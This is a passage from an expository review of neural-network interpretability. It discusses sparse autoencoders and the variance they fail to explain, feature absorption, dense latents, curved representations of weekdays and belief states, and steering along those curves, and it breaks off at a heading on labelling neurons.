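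Part of what looks like a shortage of concepts may therefore come from having too few ways to combine them. But the gates take soft scores rather than just true or false, so even the difference between 0.62 and 0.64 can affect their output. Pairing concepts at random also worked as well as learning which ones to pair, so it is doubtful that the gates recover the rules a birdwatcher would use. For example, one learned rule for the grasshopper sparrow is that the bird is mainly grey or has an olive belly, but not both.

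### Two explanations for a small gap

When a bottleneck model nearly matches an unrestricted network, the named concepts may be enough for the task. The knee X-rays are the most convincing case. Radiologists use those ten concepts directly when they assign a grade, and each X-ray has its own labels. Even the independent model, which can't learn to use extra information encoded in the decimals of the concept predictions, had an error of 0.435, no worse than the unrestricted network's 0.441.

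For the birds, the predicted scores are much more likely to have carried unnamed detail. Replacing them with what people recorded in each photograph lowers completeness from 0.97 to about 0.45, a rough estimate because it combines accuracies from two studies. But the human labels are flawed. Some workers marked the body and tail of a bird when only its head was visible, and a yes-or-no label can't record how brown a wing is. Better labels would probably raise the 37.5% accuracy, perhaps by a lot. Vemuri and colleagues report 64% for a logic model trained directly on CUB's true concepts, though they may have used different labels. Some of the extra information in the scores could therefore be finer detail about the named attributes themselves.

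Explanations of ordinary networks can have the same ambiguity. In *Concept-Based Abductive and Contrastive Explanations for Behaviors of Vision Models*, Canizales, Gopinath and colleagues (2026) look for the smallest set of named concepts that preserves a prediction when they erase all other named concepts from the activations. For some pictures of ships, "harbour" was enough to preserve the prediction "ship". But the procedure erases only named concepts, so any unnamed detail remains in the activations and can still support that prediction.

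The 112 attributes are still enough to distinguish all 200 species, because each species has a different list. The difficulty is identifying enough of those attributes from one photograph, where the bird may be half hidden or facing away, to tell which species it is. People can recognise a bird without being able to state everything they recognised it by, as McCarthy and Hayes remarked about faces.

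## How much of a network's activity can a dictionary of features recover?

Bottleneck models use short lists of concepts that people chose in advance. Researchers can also learn a list of features, called a dictionary, from a trained network's activations. Dictionaries often have tens of thousands of entries, sometimes millions, and nobody has to name the entries first. If a dictionary that large can't rebuild the activations, the problem may be with lists of features in general, not just the ones people choose.

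Current dictionaries commonly miss a fifth to a third of the variation in a network's activations. But they also fail to fully recover artificial data built entirely from a list of features, so it is hard to tell how much of the shortfall is due to the dictionary format.

### Three features in two dimensions

The superposition hypothesis, that networks fit in extra features by letting their directions overlap, is easiest to see on a small scale. Suppose a network has only two dimensions and has to store three features: newspapers, birds and coffee. It can space their directions 120 degrees apart:

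$$\phi_{\text{news}} = (1,\ 0), \quad \phi_{\text{bird}} = (-0.5,\ 0.87), \quad \phi_{\text{coffee}} = (-0.5,\ -0.87)$$

A text about newspapers alone gives the vector (1, 0). Multiplying this vector by each direction, entry by entry, and adding the products gives 1 for newspapers and −0.5 for each of the other two. If the network then applies a ReLU, which sets negative numbers to zero, it gets 1, 0 and 0, exactly the right values for the three features.

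A text about newspapers and birds gives (0.5, 0.87), with readings of 0.5, 0.5 and −1, so both features come out at half strength. A text about all three subjects gives (0, 0), the same vector as a text about none of them. Superposition therefore needs sparse features, meaning that few are active at once.

The survey *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (Shi, Li and colleagues, 2026) gives a general lower limit on overlap. If $d$ directions of length 1 share $m$ dimensions, their squared overlaps, summed over all ordered pairs, total at least $d(d-m)/m$. For three directions in two dimensions the limit is 1.5, and the arrangement above meets it, with six ordered pairs at 0.25 each. For 16,384 features in 768 dimensions, the limit allows a typical overlap as small as about 0.035, so each active feature barely changes the readings of the others.

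### Learning the directions

In a real network, researchers have the vectors but not the feature directions. A sparse autoencoder, or SAE, tries to learn them. Its encoder turns an activation vector $h$ into a much longer list of amounts $z$, and its decoder uses those amounts to rebuild the vector:

$$z = \mathrm{ReLU}\big(W_{\text{enc}}(h - b_{\text{dec}}) + b_{\text{enc}}\big), \qquad \hat h = W_{\text{dec}}\,z + b_{\text{dec}}$$

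Each entry of $z$ is called a latent, and each latent has its own direction, stored as a column of $W_{\text{dec}}$. Training adjusts the weights $W$ and the constants $b$ to minimise

$$\lVert h - \hat h\rVert^2 + \lambda \sum_i z_i$$

over many vectors. The first term is the reconstruction error. The other is a sparsity penalty, which pushes most of the amounts to zero. Some designs drop the penalty and simply keep the $k$ largest amounts.

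Researchers usually report the fraction of variance unexplained, which is the reconstruction's total squared error divided by the total squared error from always guessing the average vector. A perfect reconstruction has a value of 0.

The newspaper example shows one way error can arise. Suppose an SAE has found the three correct directions and uses them in both its encoder and its decoder, with no constants. For the text about newspapers and birds, the encoder outputs 0.5, 0.5 and 0, so the rebuilt vector is half as long as it should be. The error comes from the encoder rather than the dictionary, because the amounts 1, 1 and 0 would have rebuilt the vector perfectly.

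Complete recovery is trivial if there is no limit on how many latents can be active. For a vector with 4,096 entries, 8,192 latents are enough, one for the positive values of each entry and one for the negative values. These latents would explain nothing about the vector, like the predicates that each described one bit of a stored vector. The interesting question is how much a dictionary can recover with only a few dozen or a few hundred latents active at a time.

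### Three meanings of "dark matter"

Researchers call the activity that a dictionary fails to recover "dark matter", but they use the term for several different measurements. Shi and colleagues collect the published figures.

| What researchers measured | Model | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Variation in the activations | Claude 3 Sonnet, a middle layer | Up to 35% unexplained |
| Variation in the activations | Gemma 2 9B, layer 20 | About 19% unexplained however large the dictionary, by extrapolation |
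| Influence on the output, traced along paths through the model | An 18-layer language model | 39% passes through the unexplained remainder |
| Prompts whose explanation the researchers found satisfying | Claude 3.5 Haiku | About a quarter of those they tried |

Averaging or ranking these figures makes no sense. The 39% comes from a cross-layer transcoder, a relative of the SAE that imitates the computation of several layers. A version with a separate dictionary for each layer scored 63%. A path counts as explained only if it never passes through the remainder, so long paths have more chances to fail. The cross-layer version had shorter paths (2.3 steps on average instead of 3.7), which may explain part of the improvement. The result for Claude 3.5 Haiku rests on its researchers' own judgement, which they call hard to quantify. Only the Gemma figure comes from a refereed paper, and outsiders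 can't easily repeat the others because the models are proprietary.

The Gemma paper is by Engels, Smith and Tegmark (2024), in *Decomposing The Dark Matter of Sparse Autoencoders*. For a dictionary with $n$ latents, they fitted the curve

$$\text{fraction unexplained} = 0.186 + 2.708\, n^{-0.317}$$

This gives about 31% for 16,384 latents and about 22% for a dictionary 64 times as large. The constant, 0.186, is what would remain with an infinite dictionary if the trend continued.

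### Running the model on the reconstruction

The missing variation may affect the network's predictions a great deal or hardly at all. To find out, researchers run the language model on the rebuilt vectors, as in the fidelity tests on ResNet-50, and measure how much worse it predicts text. *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers* (Heap, Lawson and colleagues, 2025) describes a common score, which divides the increase in the model's loss (its prediction error) from using the rebuilt vectors by the increase from replacing the activations with zeros.

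This score can make a reconstruction look better than it is. In an invented example, a model's loss is 2.0 normally, 2.5 with the reconstruction and 12.0 with zeros. The score is 0.5/10, so the reconstruction appears to lose only 5% of the model's performance, but a loss 0.5 higher means the model typically gives the correct next word about 39% less probability. If researchers substitute the average vector instead of zeros and the loss is 7.0, the same reconstruction appears to lose 10%.

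The share of variance a dictionary explains is also a poor guide to how well the model performs when it runs on the dictionary's reconstructions. In *Discovering Millions of Interpretable Features with Sparse Autoencoders* (2026), He, Wang and colleagues trained dictionaries with either 80 or 160 latents active at a time on Alibaba's Qwen3 models. Using 160 latents instead of 80 made little difference to the variance explained, but the models generally predicted text better with the 160-latent reconstructions. In the 1.7-billion-parameter model, reconstructions of the main activation vectors preserved most of the performance in the first two layers, much less in the next three, and gradually more after that.

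One early result suggested that a dictionary's reconstruction errors were unusually harmful, because they raised a model's loss more than random changes of the same size did. According to Engels and colleagues, other researchers then compared the errors with steps along the difference between two real activation vectors, and the errors no longer seemed unusually harmful.

A small part of a vector sometimes accounts for most of its effect on a model's output. Shi and colleagues describe a 2026 report by Gurnee and colleagues, who built directions from how changing the activations affects the model's chance of producing each word. Sparse combinations of these directions captured only 6% to 7% of the variance in vectors for concepts. When Gurnee and colleagues swapped only that part between two concepts, the new concept appeared among the model's top five outputs in 59% of trials, compared with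 5% when they swapped everything else. We should expect some advantage because they chose the directions for their effect on words, and nobody seems to have replicated the result. Even so, it shows why a dictionary that misses 20% of the variance could miss much more or much less than 20% of what affects the output.

### Newspapers that are not documents

Even a perfect reconstruction doesn't guarantee that the latents match the network's own features. One common problem is feature splitting, in which a larger dictionary replaces one latent with several more specific ones. For example, an apostrophe latent may become several latents for apostrophes in different contexts. The network doesn't necessarily draw these finer distinctions, because the training objective can favour splitting even when the data has no finer structure. Makelov and colleagues, whose work Shi and colleagues review, generated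 points in two clusters in 100 dimensions and found that a randomly constructed dictionary of 1,000 latents had a lower training loss than the best dictionary of two.

Absorption breaks a guarantee that symbols provide. In the newspaper ontology, every newspaper is by rule a document. Suppose a network represents "document" along (1, 0) and "newspaper" along (0, 1). A scholarly article then gives (1, 0) and a newspaper gives (1, 1). A dictionary with these two directions needs both latents active at 1 for a newspaper, so the sparsity penalty is 2.

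An SAE can lower the penalty by giving the newspaper latent the direction (1, 1) and keeping the document latent at zero for newspapers. It still reconstructs both vectors perfectly, but the penalty for a newspaper falls from 2 to 1 (or to 1.41 if every direction must have length 1). Someone who used the document latent to find documents would find the articles but miss every newspaper.

A team led by David Chanin found a case of this in Gemma 2 2B. One latent responded to words beginning with S but did not activate on "short", where a latent for that word activated instead. Removing the "short" latent greatly reduced the model's preference for S over other letters, while removing any other latent had little effect. Across many dictionaries, the average absorption rate reached about 35%, and was higher in larger and sparser dictionaries. That figure depends on thresholds the team set by hand,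 and the tests covered only first letters.

Dictionaries of different sizes also divide the same activations into different units, and neither of the two that Leask and colleagues compared seems to match the network's own set of units, if it has one. They added latents from the larger dictionary to the smaller one, and those with no close counterpart there reduced its error by about 10%, so the smaller dictionary had missed something. But the larger dictionary's 49,152 latents weren't basic units. A further SAE, trained on their directions, explained 55% of their variance by treating each as a combination of about four simpler directions.

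Training the same SAE again can also give different units. Squires and Ravikumar (2026), in *A Unifying Framework for Unsupervised Concept Extraction*, describe the aim as extracting symbolic concepts from non-symbolic representations, and ask when the data determine a unique answer. The answer is not unique if, for example, two features vary independently along bell curves of equal width. The activations then form a round cloud that looks the same after any rotation, so no amount of data is enough to identify the pair of directions that produced it.

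In one comparison using real activations, Leask and colleagues found that 94% of the latents in a small dictionary had a close match in another trained from a different random start. Shi and colleagues report a 2026 study in which the latents that reappeared carried most of the information relevant to reconstruction and prediction.

### Too few features at a time

Researchers have to decide how many latents should be active on average. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso (2026) show in *Sparse but Wrong* that a bad choice produces wrong features, though researchers often treat the choice as a matter of taste.

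One experiment used data generated from 50 known features, with 11 active at a time on average. A sparse autoencoder (SAE) that could use 11 latents at a time recovered the features exactly. An SAE limited to five mixed features that tended to occur together, because each latent could then reconstruct more of the data. Its reconstruction error was 2.73, compared with 4.88 for a dictionary of the correct directions under the same limit. Training therefore led to the wrong dictionary, and a researcher who compared the two by reconstruction error would also choose it.

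Latents also mix features that rarely occur together, but with opposite signs. For example, a latent for French poetry may include the Harry Potter feature with a negative weight.

Chanin and Garriga-Alonso found that the best setting for the Gemma and Llama models they tested was around 200 active latents. They chose this number partly by measuring how much the latents' directions overlapped and partly by testing how well a few latents could detect known concepts. The figure is rough because the overlap measure sometimes gives a wide range of acceptable settings. Even so, many publicly available dictionaries use fewer than 100 active latents, so they probably contain latents that mix several features.

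### Comparisons with probes and random networks

If dictionaries find the features a network uses, their latents should make good detectors. Kantamneni and colleagues (2025) tested this on 113 yes-or-no tasks, such as whether a name belongs to a basketball player. They trained one classifier on an SAE's latents and another directly on the activations of Gemma 2 9B. The classifier trained on the latents did better on some datasets but worse on average, even when there were few examples or some labels were wrong.

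Peng, Movva and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, attribute this to the fact that the latents can't contain more information than the activations. This is the data-processing inequality, though they don't name it. This limit can't be the whole reason, because a good dictionary should make concepts easier to extract, which ought to help most when examples are scarce.

Chess gives a clearer comparison, because researchers know what is on the board. Karvonen and colleagues trained dictionaries on a transformer that had learned from records of chess games, then checked how well single latents detected properties of the board. The best dictionaries scored 0.48, and linear probes scored 0.98. The information was there in linear form, but single latents missed about half of it by this measure. The dictionaries scored 0.85 when several latents could contribute to each property.

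Heap and colleagues tested whether the usual quality scores depend on the network having learned anything. They replaced the weights of Pythia language models with random numbers and trained SAEs on the resulting activations. In many settings, these SAEs scored about as well as SAEs from the trained models, on reconstruction and on how well a short description predicted when a latent was active. The similarity was greatest in the larger models.

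In the trained models, though, latents in later layers responded to a wider range of words, while in the random models they stayed tied to one word or a few. A latent that responds only to "coffee" is easy to describe, but even an untrained network can have one, because the word already has its own starting vector.

So a high score doesn't show that a dictionary has found learned features, but dictionaries can still be useful. When the chess experiment compared latents with known facts about the board, dictionaries from the trained network scored 0.48, far above the 0.11 for those from a random network.

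### Features that are nearly always active

SAEs are supposed to produce latents that are rarely active, but some are active on 10% to 50% of tokens. Many researchers suspected that these dense latents were mistakes. To test this, Sun, Stolfo and colleagues (2025), in *Dense SAE Latents Are Features, Not Bugs*, erased the directions of the dense latents from Gemma 2 2B's activations and trained a new SAE on what was left. It learned almost no dense latents. When they instead erased the directions of an equal number of other latents, the new SAE still learned dense ones, so dense latents evidently reflect something in the activations.

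Many dense latents come in pairs with opposite directions. A latent's activation can't be negative, so an SAE needs two latents to cover both ends of one scale. Some dense latents track the model's position in a sentence or paragraph, which is always relevant. Removing another pair changed how uncertain the model's predictions were.

The most interesting pairs seem to change their meaning with the context. One pair switched between facts about a casino and the search for a buyer in one text, and between healthcare and a press conference in another. Sun and colleagues strengthened one member of each pair while the model was writing, then asked a second language model which member's examples the continuation resembled. For the eleven best pairs, the answer was unclear in at most 5% of cases when the examples came from the same text, but in 53% to 80% when they came from other texts. The pairs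 might still have a general meaning that nobody has worked out how to describe, but if they don't, there is no fixed meaning for a dictionary to record.

Peng and colleagues defend dictionaries differently. They argue that the bad results come from tasks that start with a known concept, such as detecting basketball players or making a model talk about a particular bridge. A researcher can train a probe or just write a prompt for those tasks, but a probe doesn't help someone who doesn't know which concept to look for. A dictionary can supply thousands of candidates, and researchers have used dictionaries to study which concepts predict clicks on news headlines and which ones a model represents while adding numbers.

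This seems right, and it makes dictionaries useful even if they are incomplete. But "unknown" here only means that the researcher didn't know the answer beforehand. The concept itself may be a familiar one, such as surprise, so success at this kind of discovery is weak evidence about whether networks hold distinctions that nobody has a word for.

### A bad fit or the wrong format?

The unexplained remainder could come from a badly fitted dictionary, or from structure that no sparse list of features can hold.

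A poorly fitted SAE can leave about as much activity unexplained as SAEs do on real networks, even when a complete sparse dictionary exists. Shi and colleagues report an experiment in which Korznikov and colleagues made artificial activations from 3,200 sparse features in 100 dimensions, then gave their SAEs 3,200 latents and the correct sparsity. Two common SAE designs explained about 67% of the variance, but only three of the 3,200 true directions had a close match in the dictionary. A third design recovered 99.9% of the true directions.

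The first argument for the other explanation is the constant in the fitted curves. Gao and colleagues found a similar constant and suggested that activations contain an unstructured part resembling random noise. When they trained SAEs on pure noise, error fell roughly as $n^{-0.04}$, where $n$ is the size of the dictionary, compared with $n^{-0.26}$ for the activations of GPT-2. Taken at face value, these exponents mean that halving the error requires a dictionary about 14 times larger for GPT-2 and about 34 million times larger for noise. If part of a network's activity behaves like noise, larger dictionaries will recover little of it. The limit on overlapping directions doesn't explain the constant, because it concerns linear readouts and an SAE's encoder isn't linear. Properties that vary along curves may also need many latents, each covering a short stretch.

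The errors are systematic. Engels and colleagues trained a linear map to predict each error vector from the original activation, and it explained between 15% and 72% of the variance, averaged over the vector's entries, depending on the SAE. A separate linear predictor explained 70% to 95% of the variance in the error's squared length. Rebuilt vectors tend to be about 10% too short, but the predicted errors pointed in rather different directions from the activations, so this shrinkage can't be the main reason the errors are predictable. Larger dictionaries also did poorly on mostly the same passages as smaller ones.

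As dictionaries grew, the linearly predictable part of the error shrank, but in the middle layers that Engels and colleagues studied most closely, the nonlinear part stayed about the same size. A better method of choosing the amount of each feature reduced the total error by 3% to 5% but left the nonlinear part almost unchanged, so the encoder is probably not the cause of that part. A new SAE trained on the nonlinear part left 59% of its variance unexplained, compared with 54% for one trained on the linearly predictable part. Engels and colleagues take this as evidence that the nonlinear part contains fewer ordinary features, though a five-point gap is fairly weak evidence.

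They also found that the persistent part shrank when more latents could be active. Their curve for Gemma 2 9B used dictionaries with about 60 active latents, well below the 200 or so that worked best in the smaller Gemma model. Some of the persistent 19% may therefore come from allowing too few active latents. Structure that no sparse list can capture could account for anywhere from none to most of the rest.

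## What does the geometry of representations hold that a list of features misses?

A dictionary of features treats an activation vector as a sum of separate features, each in some amount. But the values of many properties come in an order. Tuesday is next to Wednesday and far from Saturday, and 20 degrees lies between 19 and 21. In many networks, the vectors for such a property lie along a curve or curved surface, which researchers call a manifold, and neighbouring values have neighbouring vectors. A dictionary can rebuild every point on a curve without recording which points are neighbours.

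There is good evidence that these curves exist, and for some properties, editing activations along the curve gives cleaner results than editing them in a straight line. It is less clear how much of a curve a network uses. For days of the week, the best-known case, the latest experiments suggest that the model uses only seven separate points on the circle.

### Days and months in circles

In *Not All Language Model Features Are One-Dimensionally Linear*, Engels, Michaud and colleagues (2024) used SAEs to find the circles. They grouped latents with similar directions, rebuilt the activations from one group at a time, and looked at the shape the points made. In GPT-2, one group placed the days of the week in order around a circle, and two others did the same for the months and the years of the twentieth century.

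One direction can't represent the circle of days. If Monday is at (1, 0) and each later day is 51.4 degrees further round, Tuesday is at (0.62, 0.78) and Sunday is at (0.62, −0.78), so the first coordinate alone doesn't distinguish them. The two coordinates also depend on each other, since a first coordinate of 0.62 leaves only two possible values for the second. Engels and colleagues call a feature irreducible if no rotation splits it into parts that vary independently or that are never active together. The circles scored well on approximate versions of this test, but the search found few other interpretable examples.

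They then tested whether models use the circles, with prompts such as "Two days from Monday is". Mistral 7B answered 31 of 49 weekday questions and 125 of 144 month questions correctly. GPT-2 has the circles too, but it got only 8 weekday questions and 10 month questions right, about what guessing would achieve.

For the intervention, they trained a linear map from the activation at the day's name to the point

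$$\left(\cos\frac{2\pi\alpha}{7},\ \sin\frac{2\pi\alpha}{7}\right)$$

where $\alpha$ is the number of the day. They moved this point to another day's position and replaced the rest of the vector with its average over all the prompts. In the early layers of Mistral 7B and Llama 3 8B, this changed the answer almost as much as copying in the whole vector from a prompt about the other day. When they tried points inside and outside the circle in Mistral, the answer depended mainly on the angle.

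So these models read the starting day from the circle, but they may do the addition elsewhere. Feucht, Haklay and colleagues (2026) report in *Arithmetic in the Wild* that Llama-3.1-8B also represents months in a circle, yet finds the month six months after August by adding 6 and 8 to get 14, then converting 14 to February. The features it uses for the sum repeat every 2, 5 or 10 steps, which suits decimal numbers, rather than every 12, the number of months in a year.

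### The cost of naming points

Suppose a property really does fill a circle of radius 1, and a vocabulary has $n$ evenly spaced names for points on it. The worst case is a point midway between two names, at an angle of $\pi/n$ from each. Two points separated by an angle $\theta$ are $2\sin(\theta/2)$ apart in a straight line, so the worst error is

$$2\sin\frac{\pi}{2n}$$

The error is about 0.45 for 7 names and 0.26 for 12. Getting it below 0.1 takes 32 names, and halving it again takes roughly twice as many.

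The number grows much faster when a property has several parts. Suppose $d$ parts vary independently, each on a scale from 0 to 1, and a name has to be within 0.05 of the true value on every part. Each scale needs 10 names, so a separate name for every combination takes $10^d$ names. That is 1,000 names for three parts, such as the hue, saturation and lightness of a colour, and a million for six. In general, the number of names grows like $(1/\varepsilon)^d$, where $\varepsilon$ is the error allowed.

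This happens because the list gives every point its own unrelated name. A language that combines words can describe the 1,000 colours with 30 words, ten for each part. A language with numerals needs even fewer symbols. Ten digits are enough to state any angle to the nearest degree, which leaves an error of at most 0.009 on the circle.

### One curve and twenty-three labels

Goodfire's *The World Inside Neural Networks* gives an example of a property that a list of features hides. (Goodfire is a company that studies the inner workings of networks, and its researchers wrote or co-wrote most of the recent papers on this subject.) An automatic search of a language model's activations found a curve that orders words by how well they rhyme with "-ore". The curve runs from perfect rhymes such as "door", through near-rhymes such as "car", to poor rhymes such as "wire".

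Goodfire also lists the 23 SAE latents that rebuild the curve, with labels from another automatic method. None of the labels refers to rhyme. They describe things such as words beginning with "Hor", the token "Horde" in fantasy games, words about absorption, the word "Corporate" in titles, human evolutionary history, party names in legal opinions, boundaries between XML tags, and the sides of triangles.

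Seventeen of the 23 labels concern words or fragments containing "or", so a reader of the list would notice a spelling pattern, and Goodfire's description of these pieces as apparently unrelated is a bit strong. The other six look like accidents or bad labels. The list leaves out the order along the curve, where "door" comes before "car" and "car" before "wire". Goodfire doesn't report an edit along this curve, so it's unclear whether the model uses it to choose rhymes.

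### How dictionaries break up curves

A dictionary can represent a circle with only three latents. In the earlier example of superposition, three directions 120 degrees apart stood for newspapers, birds and coffee. Any point on the circle can be reached exactly by adding non-negative amounts of two of these directions. For example, the point at 60 degrees, (0.5, 0.87), is one unit of the first plus one unit of the second.

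With only three latents, rebuilding the point at 60 degrees incurs a sparsity penalty of 2. A fourth latent pointing at 60 degrees could rebuild it alone, with a penalty of 1. The penalty therefore favors adding a latent for each place on the circle where many inputs fall, even though three are enough to rebuild the circle.

*Do Sparse Autoencoders Capture Concept Manifolds?* (Bhalla, Fel and colleagues, April 2026) defines capturing a manifold as using one small, fixed group of latents to reconstruct every point on it. A sparse autoencoder (SAE) can instead tile the manifold, with different latents covering different stretches. The paper proves that an SAE can capture a manifold when its dictionary contains the right directions, the dictionary's directions overlap little enough, and the reconstruction error is low. The proof assumes an ideal method of choosing how much of each direction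 to use, which a trained encoder may not match.

Bhalla and colleagues first tested SAEs on artificial data whose underlying shapes they knew. They placed 48 shapes, including circles, spheres, helices and Möbius strips, in a 128-dimensional space, mixed a few at a time, and trained SAEs with 512 latents on the mixtures. The SAEs captured the shapes best when about four latents could be active at once. With fewer, they broke the shapes up among unrelated latents, and with more, they spread each shape over many redundant latents, which Bhalla and colleagues call dilution.

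They then trained five common designs of SAE on layer 19 of Llama-3.1-8B, and analysed only those that explained more than 85% of the variance. For curves such as temperature, colour and days of the week, they added latents one at a time and measured how well the group rebuilt the curve. The reconstruction kept improving well past the number of dimensions that the curve occupies, so none of these designs had captured the curves compactly. Individual latents responded to short, overlapping stretches. On the curve for years, most of the SAEs had some latents that became active every ten years, for a particular final digit, and others that indicated the decade. (That is fragmented, but it is also close to how people write dates.)

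Latents that each capture part of a manifold can be regrouped to some extent. Bhalla and colleagues estimated whether each pair of latents tends to be active together or to exclude each other, after accounting for how often each is active and for the influence of the other latents. Grouping latents by these links recovered known manifolds for temperature, colour and political bias, and found a new one for the degree of measurement error in scientific text. Grouping them by similarity of direction, as Engels and colleagues had done, worked poorly in the same comparison. Bhalla and colleagues call their method a workaround, because latents with mixed roles make the links less clear.

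They also suggest that curves explain why retraining an SAE can give different latents, since there are many equally good ways to cover a circle with latents. This is plausible for properties that lie on curves, but it doesn't show how much of the unexplained fifth or so of a network's activity comes from such properties.

### Beliefs as positions

Some of the most interesting manifolds represent uncertainty. Suppose an article is either serious news or satire, and a reader gives each a probability of 0.5. If the next phrase is four times as likely in satire, the probability of satire rises to 0.8. Research on language models calls such a set of probabilities a belief state, without implying that the model believes anything in the ordinary sense. For a source that moves between hidden states as it produces text, the update after symbol $x$ is

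$$b'_j = \frac{\sum_i b_i\,T^{(x)}_{ij}}{\sum_{i,k} b_i\,T^{(x)}_{ik}}$$

where $b_i$ is the probability of hidden state $i$, and $T^{(x)}_{ij}$ is the chance that the source, when in state $i$, produces $x$ and moves to state $j$.

Two contexts could give identical probabilities for the next word but call for different belief states. After "The minister", for example, news and satire may be equally likely to continue with "said" and differ only in what the minister goes on to say.

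Shai, Marzen and colleagues (2024) argued in *Transformers represent belief state geometry in their residual stream* that training on next-word prediction leads transformers to represent the whole belief state, which would include such differences. They trained transformers on artificial sources with known hidden states. With three hidden states, every belief is a point in a triangle, and for one source the theory predicted that the reachable points would form a fractal. A linear map from the network's final activations closely reproduced that fractal. But three directions, one for each hidden state, would be enough to represent any point in the triangle, so a list of the three would miss only the pattern of which beliefs can occur.

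In *The Shape of Beliefs*, Sarfati, Bigelow and colleagues (2026) found curved representations in an ordinary language model. They gave Llama-3.2-1B long lists of whole numbers drawn from a normal distribution. After about 100 numbers, the model's probabilities for the next one closely matched the true distribution. As they varied the mean from 300 to 700, the activations moved along a curve. Varying the spread produced another curve roughly at right angles to the first.

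The activations also followed changes in the evidence. When the mean jumped from 300 to 700 partway through a list, the model's estimate of the mean quickly moved to the new value. The spread widened at first, as if the model had become less certain, and took about 300 tokens to return to the correct value.

Linear probes could tell nine means apart with 87% accuracy in the first layer and 99% in the last. But a probe trained to distinguish a mean of 300 from one of 350 became less accurate on pairs further along the curve. The mean can therefore be read anywhere on the curve, but no single direction represents "higher" along all of it.

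### Steering along a curve

Researchers often steer a model by pushing its activations in a straight line from one average vector $h_0$ to another, $h_1$:

$$h(t) = (1-t)\,h_0 + t\,h_1$$

On a circle, a straight path cuts across the middle. Halfway from Monday to Thursday, it is only 0.22 from the centre and far from any day, whereas the path round the edge goes through Tuesday and Wednesday. Researchers can follow the curve by fitting a smooth function $s(u)$ through the average vectors, where $u$ is the position along the curve, and changing $u$ steadily.

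Sarfati and colleagues moved the model's estimate of the mean from 300 towards 700, first along a straight path and then along the curve. When the straight path had brought the mean to 500, the spread had grown well beyond its original 100. The path along the curve changed the mean but kept the spread much closer to 100. They tested this only with numbers, where the right answer is easy to check.

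In *Manifold Steering Reveals the Shared Geometry of Neural Network Representation and Behavior* (2026), Wurgaft, Rager and colleagues edited activations at layer 28 of Llama 3.1 8B on questions about weekdays, months, letters and ages. Edits along the curve moved probability from each day to the next, while edits along straight lines made it jump between days that aren't neighbours and sometimes made unrelated words more likely than any day. The researchers also fitted a curve to the model's output probabilities and checked how well distances between activations matched distances along it. The table gives the correlations.

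| Property | Distance along the activation curve | Straight-line distance |
|---|---|---|
| Weekdays | 0.99 | 0.89 |
| Months | 0.89 | 0.53 |
| Letters | 0.999 | 0.71 |
| Ages | 0.999 | 0.36 |

They also ran the test in reverse. They searched for edits that would make the outputs change in the natural order, and those edits traced out the curve in the activations.

Goodfire reports a similar result for a model that predicts the next picture of a simulated car in a valley. Edits along the curve for the car's position moved the car smoothly up and down the hill, while straight-line edits garbled the picture or made the car jump to another place.

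### A ring or seven spokes?

In *Spokes, not a Ring*, Gupta, Fruengel and Heimersheim (October 2026) tested whether every point on curves like these means something. They studied weekdays, mainly in Llama-3.1-8B, using sentences such as "On Monday, she missed her train." They edited layer 2 rather than layer 28 because layer 28 is close to the output, where a small change in the activations turns fairly directly into a small change in the probabilities.

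Equal steps round the ring no longer had equal effects on the model's behaviour, which barely changed near each day but changed rapidly between days. When Gupta and colleagues measured how strongly later activations responded to tiny edits, they found seven regions of low sensitivity, one for each day, stretching outwards from the centre like spokes. Part of this pattern came from the probabilities of the weekday names, but a weaker version remained without them.

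Gupta and colleagues also looked for anything that might occupy the gaps between days, such as time of day. Engels and colleagues had found that "very early" moves a day's vector towards the day before. Gupta and colleagues found the same shift, but it was at most 6.3 degrees, while neighbouring days were 44 to 60 degrees apart. Phrases such as "very rainy" caused shifts of similar size. Moving the vector halfway to the next day changed the model's predicted hour for a train by less than 0.02 hours. Equally large edits in a direction outside the plane of the ring moved the prediction 1.8 hours earlier or 1.1 hours later.

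Uncertainty didn't fill the gaps either. For sentences like "Usually on Monday, sometimes on Tuesday, her flight leaves", greater uncertainty mostly moved the vectors inwards along one day's spoke. In tens of thousands of excerpts from web pages, the vectors for each day looked widely scattered, but they fell into seven clusters once the researchers subtracted the shift that all seven days shared in each context.

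For weekdays, seven names and their order may leave out very little, because the worst error of 0.45 applies to points midway between days, which the model doesn't seem to use. Gupta and colleagues note that days are discrete, so their result may not carry over to colour or other properties that vary continuously. The means in Sarfati and colleagues' experiment do vary continuously, and the points between two averages gave sensible intermediate predictions.

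### When one direction is enough

A model may also represent values along a curve but use only their components along one straight direction. Hindupur, Orgad and colleagues (2026), in *When Models Don't Manipulate Manifolds*, asked Qwen2.5-7B which of two two-digit numbers was larger. Its vectors for numbers lay on a curve, but copying only the component along one direction from another run often changed which number the model chose.

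They traced the comparison through the network. An attention step copies the first number, $y_1$, to the position of the second, $y_2$, where the two add up to

$$x = v_1 f_1(y_1) + v_2 f_2(y_2)$$

Here $v_1$ and $v_2$ are nearly perpendicular directions, and $f_1$ and $f_2$ turn each number into an amount. A straight line in the plane of these directions separates the cases where the first number is larger from those where the second is. Some neurons compare the numbers within limited ranges, and later ones combine the results. The same approach worked for three numbers.

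This makes sense because a comparison needs only "more" or "less". A list with one feature for the size of each number would hold everything this task uses, but would miss the curve. Like Barez and colleagues, *Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models* (2026) treats directions as a useful approximation, though it says it is almost certainly false that every feature is a single direction.

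### Writing down a curve

Even where a model uses a curve, the curve may have a short symbolic description. Engels and colleagues used a one-line formula to put all seven days on a circle. The newspaper ontology could record the same cycle with one relation, *is followed by*, and seven facts. Specifying where the circle lies in a vector with 4,096 entries takes thousands more numbers, but those describe one network and aren't needed to understand weekdays. Likewise, "a bell curve with mean 500 and spread 100" exactly specifies one of Sarfati and colleagues' belief states, and changing the two numbers specifies any other.

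Curves are therefore a much bigger problem for lists of yes-or-no features than for a language with numbers and relations. To use such a language, someone still has to identify the property being measured. Wurgaft and colleagues steered along smooth curves drawn through average vectors, and they knew what the curves meant because they had chosen the days and ages beforehand. Goodfire started its search without choosing a property. "How well a word rhymes with *-ore*" is a short description, but someone had to look at the words in order along the curve to find it.

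## Can people put into words what networks have learned?

Reading examples by hand, as with the rhyme curve, is too slow for a whole model. Llama-3.1-8B has 458,752 neurons in its MLP layers. Researchers now mostly use other language models to write a short label for each unit (a neuron or an entry in a learned dictionary).

The labels researchers give to what networks have learned are often wrong or incomplete, but much of this comes from how the labels are produced. In 2026 several groups reported that people can describe the role of most neurons, although it often takes a whole sentence. It is much harder to show that a set of descriptions leaves out nothing important.

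### Writing a label and scoring it

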